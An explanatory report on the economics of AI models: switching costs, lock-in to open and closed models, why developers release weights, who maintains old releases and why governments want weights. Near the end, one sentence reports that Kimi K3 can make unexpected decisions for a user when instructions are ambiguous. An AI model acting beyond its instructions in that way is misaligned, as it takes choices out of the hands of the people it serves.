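It is worth switching to a cheaper model only if the total saving, in today's money, exceeds the one-off cost of moving plus the value of anything the firm permanently gives up. The new model may do the work slightly worse, for example, or its supplier may promise less.

### When a switch pays for itself

As a formula, a firm gains by switching if

s × A > F + q × A

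Here, s is the monthly saving, F is the one-off cost of the move, and q is the monthly cost of any lasting loss of quality or assurance. A converts a monthly amount into a total in today's money. If a firm expects to keep the new model for two years and discounts future money at 1% a month, A is about 21.

At the average prices of summer 2025, a hospital that uses 20 million tokens a day would save about $980 a month by moving from a closed model to a hosted open one. Over two years, those savings are worth about $21,000. If rewriting and retesting the summariser cost $50,000, the hospital would do better to keep the closed model. A firm that uses a billion tokens a day would save $48,900 a month, worth about $1 million over the same period, and could afford a much more expensive move. The cost of moving depends mainly on how many applications a firm has and how carefully it must test them,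 so firms that use many tokens in a few applications have the most to gain. This fits the pattern on Vercel's gateway, where open-weight models took a large share of tokens but few enterprise customers used them.

A small loss of quality can matter more than the cost of switching. Suppose the hospital produces a thousand summaries a day, and an extra 1% of them need three minutes of correction each with the cheaper model. Those corrections take 15 hours of a doctor's time a month. At $100 an hour, they cost $1,500, which is more than the hospital saves on tokens.

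### Low prices first, higher prices later

Economists use the term "switching cost" for the one-off cost of moving from one seller to another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces it to any investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with another. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) separates learning costs from transactional ones. A customer who has learned to use two products can return to the first without learning it again, but faces a transactional cost on every move, such as the trouble of closing one account and opening another. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) also includes costs that sellers create on purpose, for example by offering discounts for repeat purchases.

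Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two identical sellers, one customer and two periods. Supplying the customer costs a seller c1 in the first period and c2 in the second, and changing sellers costs the customer s. In the second period, the rival will not charge less than c2, so the current seller can charge almost c2 + s without losing the customer. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it in the first period, which drives the first price down to c1 − s. If supply costs $10 in each period and switching costs $4, the customer pays $6 and then $14.

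The customer's total is $20, the same as it would be without a switching cost. Klemperer warns that this seldom happens in real markets. In most models, switching costs raise sellers' profits, because each seller concentrates on its own customers and makes little effort to win its rivals'. He adds that there is little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits in practice.

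According to Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, a seller that must charge old and new customers the same price has to compromise between a low price that wins market share and a high price that earns more profit from customers who are already tied in. A seller with many tied customers leans towards the high price, so an entrant can win new customers without persuading anybody to switch.

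Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied the market for AI models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They describe how xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model for programmers, when it launched in August 2025. One popular coding application offered it free, and it won a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week. Use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, so most of Grok's traffic seems to have been new work.

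The evidence that suppliers charge more later is weaker. Demirer and colleagues find that closed models usually keep their launch price for as long as they are sold, and that successors often launch at about the same price. But a supplier can profit from locked-in customers without raising prices. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, so a customer who stayed with an old model at its launch price paid more and more relative to the alternatives. It is unclear whether suppliers planned this, because the researchers could not see the suppliers' costs.

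Suppliers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, because they can reuse stored results. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a supplier may gain more by using these stored results to retain customers than by passing the savings on at once. AT&T's router already keeps some requests on an expensive model to get that discount.

### What a firm has to redo

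Connecting to a new model is often easier than moving what a firm has built around its old one. Taboga lists prompt libraries, internal tests, tool connections, access policies and the history of past conversations among the things that customers cannot easily take with them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, makes it easier to connect models to tools, but sign-in systems and the choice of model remain partly specific to each supplier. Memory and searchable document collections stored by the supplier are even harder to move. Switching can therefore become more expensive even while the price of tokens falls.

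The table applies these costs to the hospital's summariser.

| What the hospital built | Why it has to do the work again |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions tuned to one model | Another model may handle the same instructions differently |
| Test notes chosen to catch the old model's errors | The new model may make errors that these tests miss |
| Access to the records system | Staff must issue new credentials and review what the model may read |
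| Stored conversations and indexed documents | Staff must export them, if the supplier allows it, and rebuild the index |
| Doctors' habits | Doctors know where the old model tends to go wrong and must learn this again |

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* treats the kind of experience in the last row as a form of lock-in. As a firm's staff learn a model's strengths and typical failures, they can adapt later versions of it more cheaply, but with an unfamiliar model they would have to start over. Switching could also put the hospital's patients at risk, because doctors who have learned to check the doses may not think to check the allergies if the new model gets those wrong instead.

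A firm that gives up a supplier's promises goes without them every month it uses the new model, however smoothly it switches, so this loss belongs to q, the lasting loss, rather than F. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies often need documented data handling, audits, support and a supplier they can hold to a contract, and a downloaded file provides none of these. A host can provide some of them for an open model, for a fee.

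### What customers did in the summer of 2025

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure how far customers favour closed models. It combines OpenRouter's usage and prices from May to September 2025 with scores from public tests. Open models handled only about 21% of the tokens, although they cost 87% less per token on average, and they brought in about 4% of the revenue.

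Open and closed models differed much less in test scores than in price. Weighted by use, open models scored 89.6% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 83.3% as high on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model's GPQA score also fell, from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

Nagle and Yue then compared the use of open models with that of closed models of similar price and ability. They ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The regression related the logarithm of each model's token use in July 2025 to whether the model was open, its test scores and the logarithm of its price. The coefficient on openness ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1 across versions of the regression. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1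 is 0.12, open models received 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The regression that includes every test score covers only 82 models and explains about 43% of the variation in use. When the researchers let the link between scores and use differ for open and closed models, the coefficient stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant. The regression also counts each model once, so when a developer publishes many sizes of an open model, its users split among them and each size looks unpopular. Demirer and colleagues counted 434 open models and 217 closed ones on OpenRouter by December 2025.

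Customers used OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 orders of magnitude more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, for example, even though Qwen scored higher on GPQA (0.75 to 0.67) and LiveCodeBench (0.52 to 0.46). Qwen was also cheaper, at $0.18 per million input tokens compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

### Where the $24.8 billion comes from

To put a value on such choices, Nagle and Yue simulated a market in which customers always left a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on a test. Using 14 weeks of OpenRouter data from June to August 2025, they moved all of each closed model's tokens for the week to such an open model whenever one existed. They repeated this with four tests and three rules for choosing among several suitable open models.

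About 92% of the closed models, accounting for 79% of closed-model tokens, had a better and cheaper open rival by this standard. Switching cut the average price by 70.7% and raised the average score by 14.3%. The saving ranged from 57.4% to 80.0% of spending, with a median of 70.6%.

The researchers then applied the median to the whole market for models sold by the token, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, and got a possible saving of $24.8 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the market figure, which they do not claim is very precise.

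OpenRouter handled about 1% of that market or less, so the calculation assumes that its customers resemble the market's other customers. Nagle and Yue based the market figure on estimates by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which they read as $3.5 billion of spending in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to these two numbers, which implies another $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025. Their appendix also gives a straight-line fit, which puts the 2025 total at $21.2 billion, and a power curve, which puts it at $24.9 billion. With these totals, the same 70.6% saving would be $15.0 billion or $17.6 billion.

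The starting figures may be a bigger problem. Demirer and colleagues describe the same Menlo estimates as a rise in spending from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If those are annual rates, firms spent only about $3 billion in those six months, and the market was far smaller than Nagle and Yue assumed. Their two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, give larger estimates of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

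The simulation also assumes that an open model needs as many tokens as the closed model it replaces, which was not true of Kimi K3 a year later. It holds prices fixed, although hosts might run short of chips and closed suppliers might offer discounts if most of their customers began to leave. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle acknowledges that the $25 billion figure also leaves out switching costs, which vary greatly between users. He expects switching to be costly in the short run even where it saves money in the long run.

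Some of the saving does not require open models, since customers could also cut costs by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one, as Nagle and Yue acknowledge. They also simulated the reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending rose by only 1.0% to 3.5%, partly because few customers used open models and partly because cheap closed models were available.

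The $24.8 billion is therefore a rough sign that customers were paying a lot for something other than test scores, but a poor forecast of what firms would save.

### Why the study cannot say what they were paying for

Nagle and Yue observed each model's price, scores and total use. Anything else that affects customers' choices falls into the same unexplained gap, and they can't separate one reason from another with this data. A firm might use GPT-4.1 because its prompts suit that model, because its lawyers trust OpenAI, because it wants support, or because nobody there has heard of Qwen. It might also have tried Qwen and found that the model did the firm's work badly despite its scores.

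The researchers list most of these possibilities themselves, along with fears about data security and mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that using an open model makes a firm's private data public. Taboga takes their results as evidence that switching costs matter. The data don't establish this, since customers can change models on OpenRouter with very little technical work. Prompts, tests and staff habits could still keep them from switching, but so could distrust or a real difference in quality.

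Public tests are an especially plausible source of error. Demirer and colleagues find that models with similar overall scores lead in different kinds of work, which suggests that customers notice differences that don't show up in an average score. A hospital cares whether a model omits allergies, and a high score on science questions is weak evidence that it won't.

Data that followed individual customers over time could separate some of these causes. If switching costs explained the gap, firms starting a new project would choose open models more often than firms with an existing one. If distrust explained it, both groups of firms would avoid open models. If the tests were misleading, many firms would try an open model and go back. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study of television viewers that used such data to distinguish switching costs from the cost of searching for alternatives. It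 concluded that 72% of viewers acted as if they faced switching costs between channels and 28% as if they faced search costs.

No published study appears to do the same for AI models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) comes a little closer, with request data that shows customers using old and new versions of open-weight models side by side. This suggests that customers are slow to switch even when both versions are open, but the data is a single snapshot, so we can't tell from it how long any of them took to switch.

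### Do firms rely on one model?

A month after Nagle and Yue's study, Demirer and colleagues found a similar price gap. They compared 152 models using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages eight tests. Open models were almost 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score. They suggest that open models are little used either because the index misses important abilities or because customers value them less for reasons of brand, privacy or support.

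Demirer and colleagues' Azure data show use by individual firms, which OpenRouter's public figures do not. In mid-2023, more than 75% of firms used a single model in a given month. By mid-2025, slightly over half did. Most firms that used several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms were experimenting with the others.

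This concentration is weak evidence of lock-in. A firm with one application may need only one model, and a firm that uses several may buy the others outside Azure. OpenAI's models were also the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so the figures are of little use for explaining how firms choose between open and closed models.

Customers evidently could change models quickly when new ones arrived, but many stayed with the same developer. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using its older models fell steeply and immediately. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived on OpenRouter in February 2025, it gained almost as many tokens of usage as Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost, with little effect on other developers' models. Familiar behaviour, existing contracts or a preference for Claude could each explain this.

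### What the shift of 2026 changes

Both studies ended before the large move to open-weight models on OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway in 2026. These customers had reasons to stay with closed models in 2025, but they switched soon afterward.

However, market shares can shift in a growing market even if few existing customers switch. On OpenRouter, use of the leading US laboratories' closed models kept growing even as their share fell. Much of the new work apparently went to open models from the start, when there were no old prompts or tests to abandon. Klemperer's theory predicts this kind of entry. Some firms did move existing work. Taboga cites reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

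The shift fits Nagle and Yue's view that customers were slow to notice a bargain, but customers may instead have been waiting for better open models. Perhaps the 2025 models scored well on tests but did poorly on long, practical tasks. The rise in spending on Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 for harder work supports this second explanation. If it is right, many customers were sensible to stay with closed models in 2025, and much of the $24.8 billion could not have been saved.

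Demirer and colleagues also give a reason not to project the 2026 trend forward. They report that the open share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up xAI's closed models. The peak is uncertain, since they report elsewhere in the paper that the open share was consistently below 30%, and Nagle and Yue find 15% to 30% over the summer. Both studies still show that shares can change within months.

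There is much less evidence about large, cautious organisations. The Azure data end in June 2025, and nobody has published a comparable series for 2026. Even on Vercel's gateway, closed models still accounted for most of the estimated spending in August. A hospital with one tested summariser may be in much the same position as a year earlier.

### Does an open-weight model end lock-in or move it?

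In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in a public letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. This is largely true of lock-in to a hosting company. A hospital that dislikes its host's price or service can move the same weights to another company and keep its prompts, most of its tests and its doctors' experience with the model.

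Many open models have only one host, however. In late 2025 Demirer and colleagues found 137 such models on OpenRouter, compared with 14 that had at least ten hosts. Hosts of the same model also differ in speed and in how much text they accept, and some may run it at lower numerical precision. The hospital should therefore repeat its most important tests when it changes host, even though the model's name stays the same.

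Customers respond to price when they choose a host, though less than one might expect when the weights are the same. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains about 1.1% more tokens in the short run. Across different models, a16z found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because better models tend to cost more and because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many customers, but they are consistent with the idea that changing host is easier than changing model.

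Switching to a different model family brings back most of the costs in the hospital's table and adds some new ones. If the medical software company has fine-tuned Qwen on clinical notes, it cannot transfer the changed weights to a Llama or DeepSeek model. It can reuse the notes, but it has to train and test again. A self-hosting hospital may also have bought a server that is too small for the new model. And because nobody else is watching its copy for faults, it may have done more safety testing than a customer of a closed model would, and it has to repeat that testing on the new model.

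*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* studies this problem with a theoretical model in which a firm learns to adapt one developer's product and later considers a rival's. The more of that experience carries over to the rival's product, the harder it is for the first developer to keep the firm as a customer. A firm can carry over more of its experience by keeping its training examples, test cases and records of past errors in a form that works with any model, and by avoiding instructions that depend on one model's quirks.

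Lock-in to an open family also carries a different risk from lock-in to a closed supplier, which is that the developer may stop publishing new weights. Farrell and Klemperer's seller can raise its price in the second period because its customer would have to pay to switch. The developer of an open-weight model has little room to do this, since other hosts will keep selling access to the weights already published and changing hosts costs the customer little. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own applications and a paid service. A firm that had built on Llama kept a working model, but to get a better one it had to become Meta's customer or start again with another family.

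## Why do developers give model weights away?

Many developers that publish weights make their money from something customers need to use a model, such as chips or cloud computing. A free model makes that product more valuable. This explanation fits Nvidia and Alibaba well, but Meta and OpenAI only in part. It hardly fits laboratories such as Moonshot, which mainly sell access to models.

### Making the other product cheap

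Two products are complements when customers usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer and entrepreneur Joel Spolsky argues that a company should therefore try to make the complements of its own product into commodities, meaning goods so alike that competition pushes their price down to the lowest sustainable level.

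Spolsky used the rule to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting company, and firms that spend less on software have more reason to hire consultants. Microsoft had done something similar with hardware by licensing its operating system to IBM without exclusive rights, then selling the same system to the companies that copied IBM's PC. Computers became cheap, and each one needed an operating system.

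Spolsky argues that Netscape gave away its web browser to sell more server software, but he concedes that its managers probably didn't know what they were doing and went along with their programmers. Releasing model weights can likewise suit an AI developer's interests without anyone there having planned it that way.

### A worked example

Suppose that each job a customer wants done needs one unit of a model and one unit of cloud computing, and that neither costs anything to supply. The number of jobs customers want is

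Q = 10 − (price of the model + price of the cloud)

If one monopolist sells the model and another sells the cloud, each does best by subtracting the other's price from 10 and charging half the result. Both are doing this only when each charges 3.33. If the model is free, the cloud seller charges 5.

| Arrangement | Total price | Jobs done | Cloud seller earns | Model seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
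| Two separate monopolists | 6.67 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Free model, one cloud seller | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| One company sells both | 5 | 5 | 25 from the pair | (same company) |

The cloud seller gains 13.9 when the model becomes free, so it would pay up to that much to train a free model itself or to have someone else publish one. Customers gain too, because the total price falls. The separate sellers did badly because each ignored the business that the other lost when it set a high price.

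However, a company that owns both products can also earn 25 while keeping the weights secret. In this example, a cloud company with a good closed model gains nothing by publishing it.

The company could even lose income by publishing its model, since other clouds can then host it. If rivals took half of the business without cutting prices, the company's income would fall from 25 to 12.5. To recover that loss, openness would have to raise the number of jobs customers want at a price of zero from 10 to about 14. If the rivals also cut their prices, an increase to 14 would not be enough.

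A company that could sell its model needs a reason to give it away. Outsiders might improve the model, customers might adopt it faster, or the release might hurt a rival that depends on selling models. The company also needs a complementary product or service that competitors can't easily supply.

### Nvidia

Nvidia sells a complement to AI models, as the main supplier of the chips that run them. It publishes its Nemotron models for free, along with training data and recipes. In ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*, Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice-president who leads deep-learning research, says that the company grows whenever AI grows and that the programme is not charity. Any team that builds on an open model may later buy computing power.

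Catanzaro also gives a technical reason. To design its next chips, Nvidia has to know where AI is heading, and it learns this by building models. According to Nvidia's *Open Secret*, work on Nemotron led to a number format that uses only four bits per weight during training, which is influencing the design of future systems. Nvidia could learn some of this from private models, but Catanzaro thinks a team can easily fool itself about a model that no outsider has tried.

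Developers can also benefit from improvements made by outsiders. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen to improve Nemotron's training data, and Qwen3-Next in turn uses a technique from researchers at Nvidia and MIT. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats this kind of openness as outsourcing, in which leading firms move part of the work of producing AI outside the company. Competitors can use the results too, which is less of a problem for a company that sells chips than for one that sells models.

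Nvidia also has a chip business to defend. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, notes that Chinese companies have recently built the most capable open-weight models and are also building alternatives to Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. DeepSeek has reportedly trained a forthcoming model entirely on Huawei's chips. A free model that runs best on Huawei's hardware raises demand for that hardware. Spolsky criticised the computer maker Sun for promoting both free software and Java, which lets the same program run on any machine, because Sun was helping its customers switch to other companies' computers. Open models that run equally well on every chip could similarly help Nvidia's customers switch to other companies' chips.

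In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. CTech's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* describes the purchase as a bet that open models will create demand while some of Nvidia's largest customers design their own chips. Nvidia promises that the site will not require users to have its chips and will keep supporting rival hardware. If Nvidia keeps that promise, it gains mainly from the general growth of AI.

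Companies may also support open models out of self-interest. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt competitors. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

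It is unclear how much Nvidia spends on open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia plans to invest $26 billion in them over five years, citing a financial filing and confirmation from executives. But *Nvidia open-weight models*, a blog post that quotes the filing, points out that the $26 billion is for commitments to rent cloud services, which support Nvidia's research and its own cloud business. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the budget for Nemotron.

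### Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI

Alibaba resembles the cloud seller in the worked example. It publishes Qwen and charges customers to run it on Alibaba's cloud, as IBM does with its Granite models and watsonx service. Each model that others derive from Qwen could bring Alibaba a cloud customer. But any other cloud can host those models, so Alibaba's complement is easier to replace than Nvidia's. This motive is inferred from what Alibaba sells.

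Meta has changed direction twice in 2026. In April it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to publish those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

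Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the August release. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions that he believes help foreign laboratories. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) reports that he mentions open source at least 16 times and emphasises American leadership in it. These political arguments don't explain how Meta would earn back the cost of a free model.

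Advertising more likely explains how Meta can afford to give weights away than why it does so. *Meta Sparks A Price War* observes that Meta can pay for its models with advertising income, while other laboratories depend on subscriptions and model sales. The article is about Muse Spark 1.1, a paid model that Meta priced low, and quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other laboratories have "very high margins". Meta can therefore put pressure on its rivals with a cheap closed model, without publishing any weights. Free models are also tied much less closely to Meta's advertising than to Nvidia's chip sales, which may be why Meta's policy has been less steady.

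OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and enable new kinds of research. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying that April that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

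A hospital that is not allowed to send its notes outside the organization cannot buy OpenAI's ordinary service, so OpenAI loses little by giving it a free model and may win a customer for other work. OpenAI loses more if its paying customers also find the free model good enough. As of 2026, it had limited that risk by keeping its leading models closed.

Nvidia has become more open. Catanzaro says the company has replaced its own licences with OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation designed for open AI models. Nvidia also plans to bring in outside partners while it is still building a model, since it intends to publish the result anyway.

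### Laboratories that sell mainly models

Moonshot and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, have no chip business or large cloud business that would benefit from cheaper models. In the worked example, they correspond to the model seller whose income falls from 11.1 to zero. They still earn money by running their own models, but other hosts can undercut them.

Publicity may be worth more to a developer than the sales it loses by giving its weights away. Taboga cites a report that, in the days after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was seeking a Hong Kong stock-market listing at a value of about $30 billion. That was about a hundred times its annual revenue, which was then running at about $300 million. A company in that position depends on investors' belief in its future growth, and a famous free model may strengthen that belief more than a few months of extra sales would. Chinese state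 support may also lower Moonshot's costs. Neither publicity nor state support explains how Moonshot will make money from its weights in the long run.

Share price changes are some evidence of which companies a free model threatens. Taboga compared these changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, measuring from the close of the first day to the close of the last.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
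|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No price | −35.1% |

The broad market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. According to Taboga, investors drew different lessons from the two models. DeepSeek reported very low training costs, so investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. There was no such cost news with Kimi K3. It was another good model priced much like other leading ones, so it mattered most to companies selling similar models. Until it was released, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model.

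Taboga argues that Alibaba and Tencent escaped large losses because they own complementary assets, such as cloud computing, other products and existing customers. These assets keep their value, and may gain value, when another company publishes a good model.

The figures don't show what caused the declines. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga did not adjust for any of this, and chose the dates partly from market commentary about when prices had reacted. Other news could have hidden part of a model's effect or exaggerated it, so the true effect may have been larger or smaller than the declines.

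Zhipu's fall is so much larger than the market's that something specific to the company, or to companies like it, probably caused it. Kimi K3 is the obvious candidate. Alibaba's small loss is weaker evidence for the value of complements than it looks. If models made up 5% of Alibaba's value and that part fell by 35%, its shares would fall by only 1.75%, even if its cloud gained nothing from K3. Taboga raises a similar problem with the American technology companies, whose AI laboratories are one part of a much larger business. There are also no share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax from January 2025, so we can't tell whether such companies would have done just as badly after R1.

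Nvidia's later revenue supports the argument about complements better than the share prices do. Taboga reports that the company's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in February–April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months of 2026. Cheaper models evidently did not cause the fall in demand for chips that investors had feared. They may have increased demand, though spending by the developers of closed models was also growing.

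### When does a developer gain by being open?

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* answers this question for a developer that sells access to its own model and does not sell chips. The developer is the only supplier in the first of two periods. It chooses a high or low fee, w, and a level of openness, η, which measures how much easier the weights, documentation, tools and licence terms make the model to adapt. In the second period, a rival offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

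A deployer, such as the company that builds the hospital's summariser, has to spend more to make its application better. Reaching quality Q in the first period costs it

cQ² / (1 + η)

where c sets how expensive adaptation is in general. People use a better application more, so Q also stands for the amount of use. The deployer earns θ from each use and pays the developer w. It makes the most profit by choosing

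Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Both greater openness and a lower fee therefore lead to a better application and more use.

Openness has a cost for the developer in the second period, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations to adapt the rival's model. What ties the deployer to the first developer is experience with its model, which grows with use. The strength of this effect is k. With both models at the same fee, the deployer stays if

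kQ ≥ η

that is, if its experience with the old model saves it at least as much as the published material saves it on the new one.

The developer then has three strategies worth considering. The table shows the result of each for three values of k, using numbers from one of the paper's illustrations (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5).

| Strength of learning, k | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | First-period use, Q | Deployer's next model |
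|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | The rival's |
| 0.21 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | The developer's |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | The developer's |

When the deployer's experience with a model matters little, the developer cannot keep the deployer at a reasonable cost. It might as well be fully open, charge a high fee while it can, and let the deployer leave. When experience matters more, the developer keeps the deployer by disclosing less. When experience matters a great deal, the developer can make most of the material public and cut its fee to encourage heavy use. The deployer then learns so much about the model that it stays.

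Openness can therefore fall and then rise as learning becomes more important. A legal duty to be fully open is therefore risky. At k = 0.25, it would make the rival so attractive that the developer could not keep the deployer. The developer would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. The researchers call this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later benefit of a rival model that is easier to adapt. The trap can disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to the new model.

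The theory applies best to a developer like Alibaba when its customers use its own cloud. It assumes that the deployer pays the developer for every use, which is not true when a firm buys an open model from an independent host. It also assumes that competing models are about equally capable, but firms often change models to get a more capable one. The researchers do not test the theory against data, and they caution that differences in quality, marketing or complementary products could produce the same patterns. Meta's closed release in April also replaced a model family that had disappointed many users, so it is not clear evidence of a switch from "Harvest" to "Defend".

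### Who looks after an old release?

A developer that follows the "Harvest" strategy expects to lose its customer. The customer may keep running the old model, because the developer cannot take back published weights, but it stops paying the developer. The theory doesn't cover maintenance, but such a developer has no obvious reason to pay to fix faults in the old model.

A developer that earns money from a complementary product has a similar problem. Suppose the hospital runs a two-year-old Nemotron model on chips it bought from Nvidia. If the model starts leaving allergies out of summaries after doctors change how they write their notes, Nvidia loses no income from the model, because it earned none. It has already sold the chips, and the hospital may buy more to run a larger replacement. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, loses the hospital's payments as soon as the hospital cancels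 the service.

The developer may not hear about the fault either. Taboga says that a company running a service collects its customers' conversations and corrections, information that others can't easily buy. A hospital that runs its own copy sends none of this back, often because it chose self-hosting to keep notes private. Catanzaro values release partly because it brings outside feedback, but that feedback is voluntary. Programmers who publish their own versions of Nemotron are more likely to give it than a doctor who has found a bad summary.

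Even a developer that knows about a fault and wants to fix it gets less for its money with open weights, because it pays for the whole correction but only the adopters who install it benefit. The complaints about maintenance and support in Mozilla's survey fit this argument, but they could also reflect staff shortages at the firms that adopt the models.

Llama shows the risk of adopting a model that its developer may later abandon. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's closed release in April worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. By August, The Star wrote that Llama appeared to be heading for retirement. Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site, with documentation that can help a hospital run the models but doesn't commit Meta to fixing faults found later.

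Developers of closed models also retire old versions, and customers then lose access to them. This is inconvenient, but it forces customers to move to a maintained version. An open-weight model can stay in service for years after its developer stops maintaining it.

The best reply to these worries is that developers release models repeatedly and need people to trust the next one. Catanzaro says a steady programme earns more trust than any single release. On this view, Nvidia would damage the market for future Nemotron models, and perhaps for its chips, if it ignored a serious fault in an old one. A company that has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the main website for open models has a lot to lose if firms decide such models are unsafe. Moonshot has some of the same incentive, and it has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions for a user when instructions are ambiguous.

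Concern for its reputation gives a developer a reason to fix a fault when it expects to lose more in future business than the repair would cost. That loss depends on whether other customers hear about the fault and blame the developer. They probably will if a researcher publishes a way to break a popular model's safety training. They may never hear that a model left an allergy out of a summary at one hospital, and if they do, the fault may lie with the company that fine-tuned the model. The incentive also weakens when a developer plans to stop publishing weights, as Meta seemed to be doing in April.

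A developer can also protect its reputation without repairing old models. Catanzaro's case for a steady programme starts from the view that AI moves so fast that every model is obsolete before it ships. If so, the natural response to a fault is to fix it in the next release. This suits a software company that changes models every few weeks, but the hospital would have to retest its summariser before using the new model. Until it finished testing, it would be running the version with the known fault.

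## Why do governments choose open weights, and which do they refuse?

Governments choose open-weight models mainly so that no outside company can read their data, limit how they use a model or take it away. Some governments refuse Chinese open-weight models, even though they could run them without the developer's help. During 2026, American officials considered several ways to limit companies' use of these models, but by late November they had not imposed a general ban.

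### Four reasons to want the weights

A government can order suppliers based in its country to hand over customers' data, sometimes including data stored abroad. France's digital directorate, DINUM, reduces this risk by running open-weight models from developers such as Meta and Mistral on infrastructure under French control. Ministries can build their own tools on this service, called Albert. The weights are free, but the state pays for chips and staff. Keeping the data in France did not guarantee a useful tool. Advisers at the France Services offices, which help the public with paperwork, tested an assistant based on Albert, but the government did not extend it to the whole network.

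A foreign government can also cut off a closed model, as customers outside the United States found when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026. South Korea wants its own models and has budgeted about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) for a programme to develop them. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from the programme because Naver's model used a part of Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Korean users with a copy of Qwen could keep using it, but Alibaba would still decide whether to publish a better model. At that stage South Korea was paying to develop models that had little public use.

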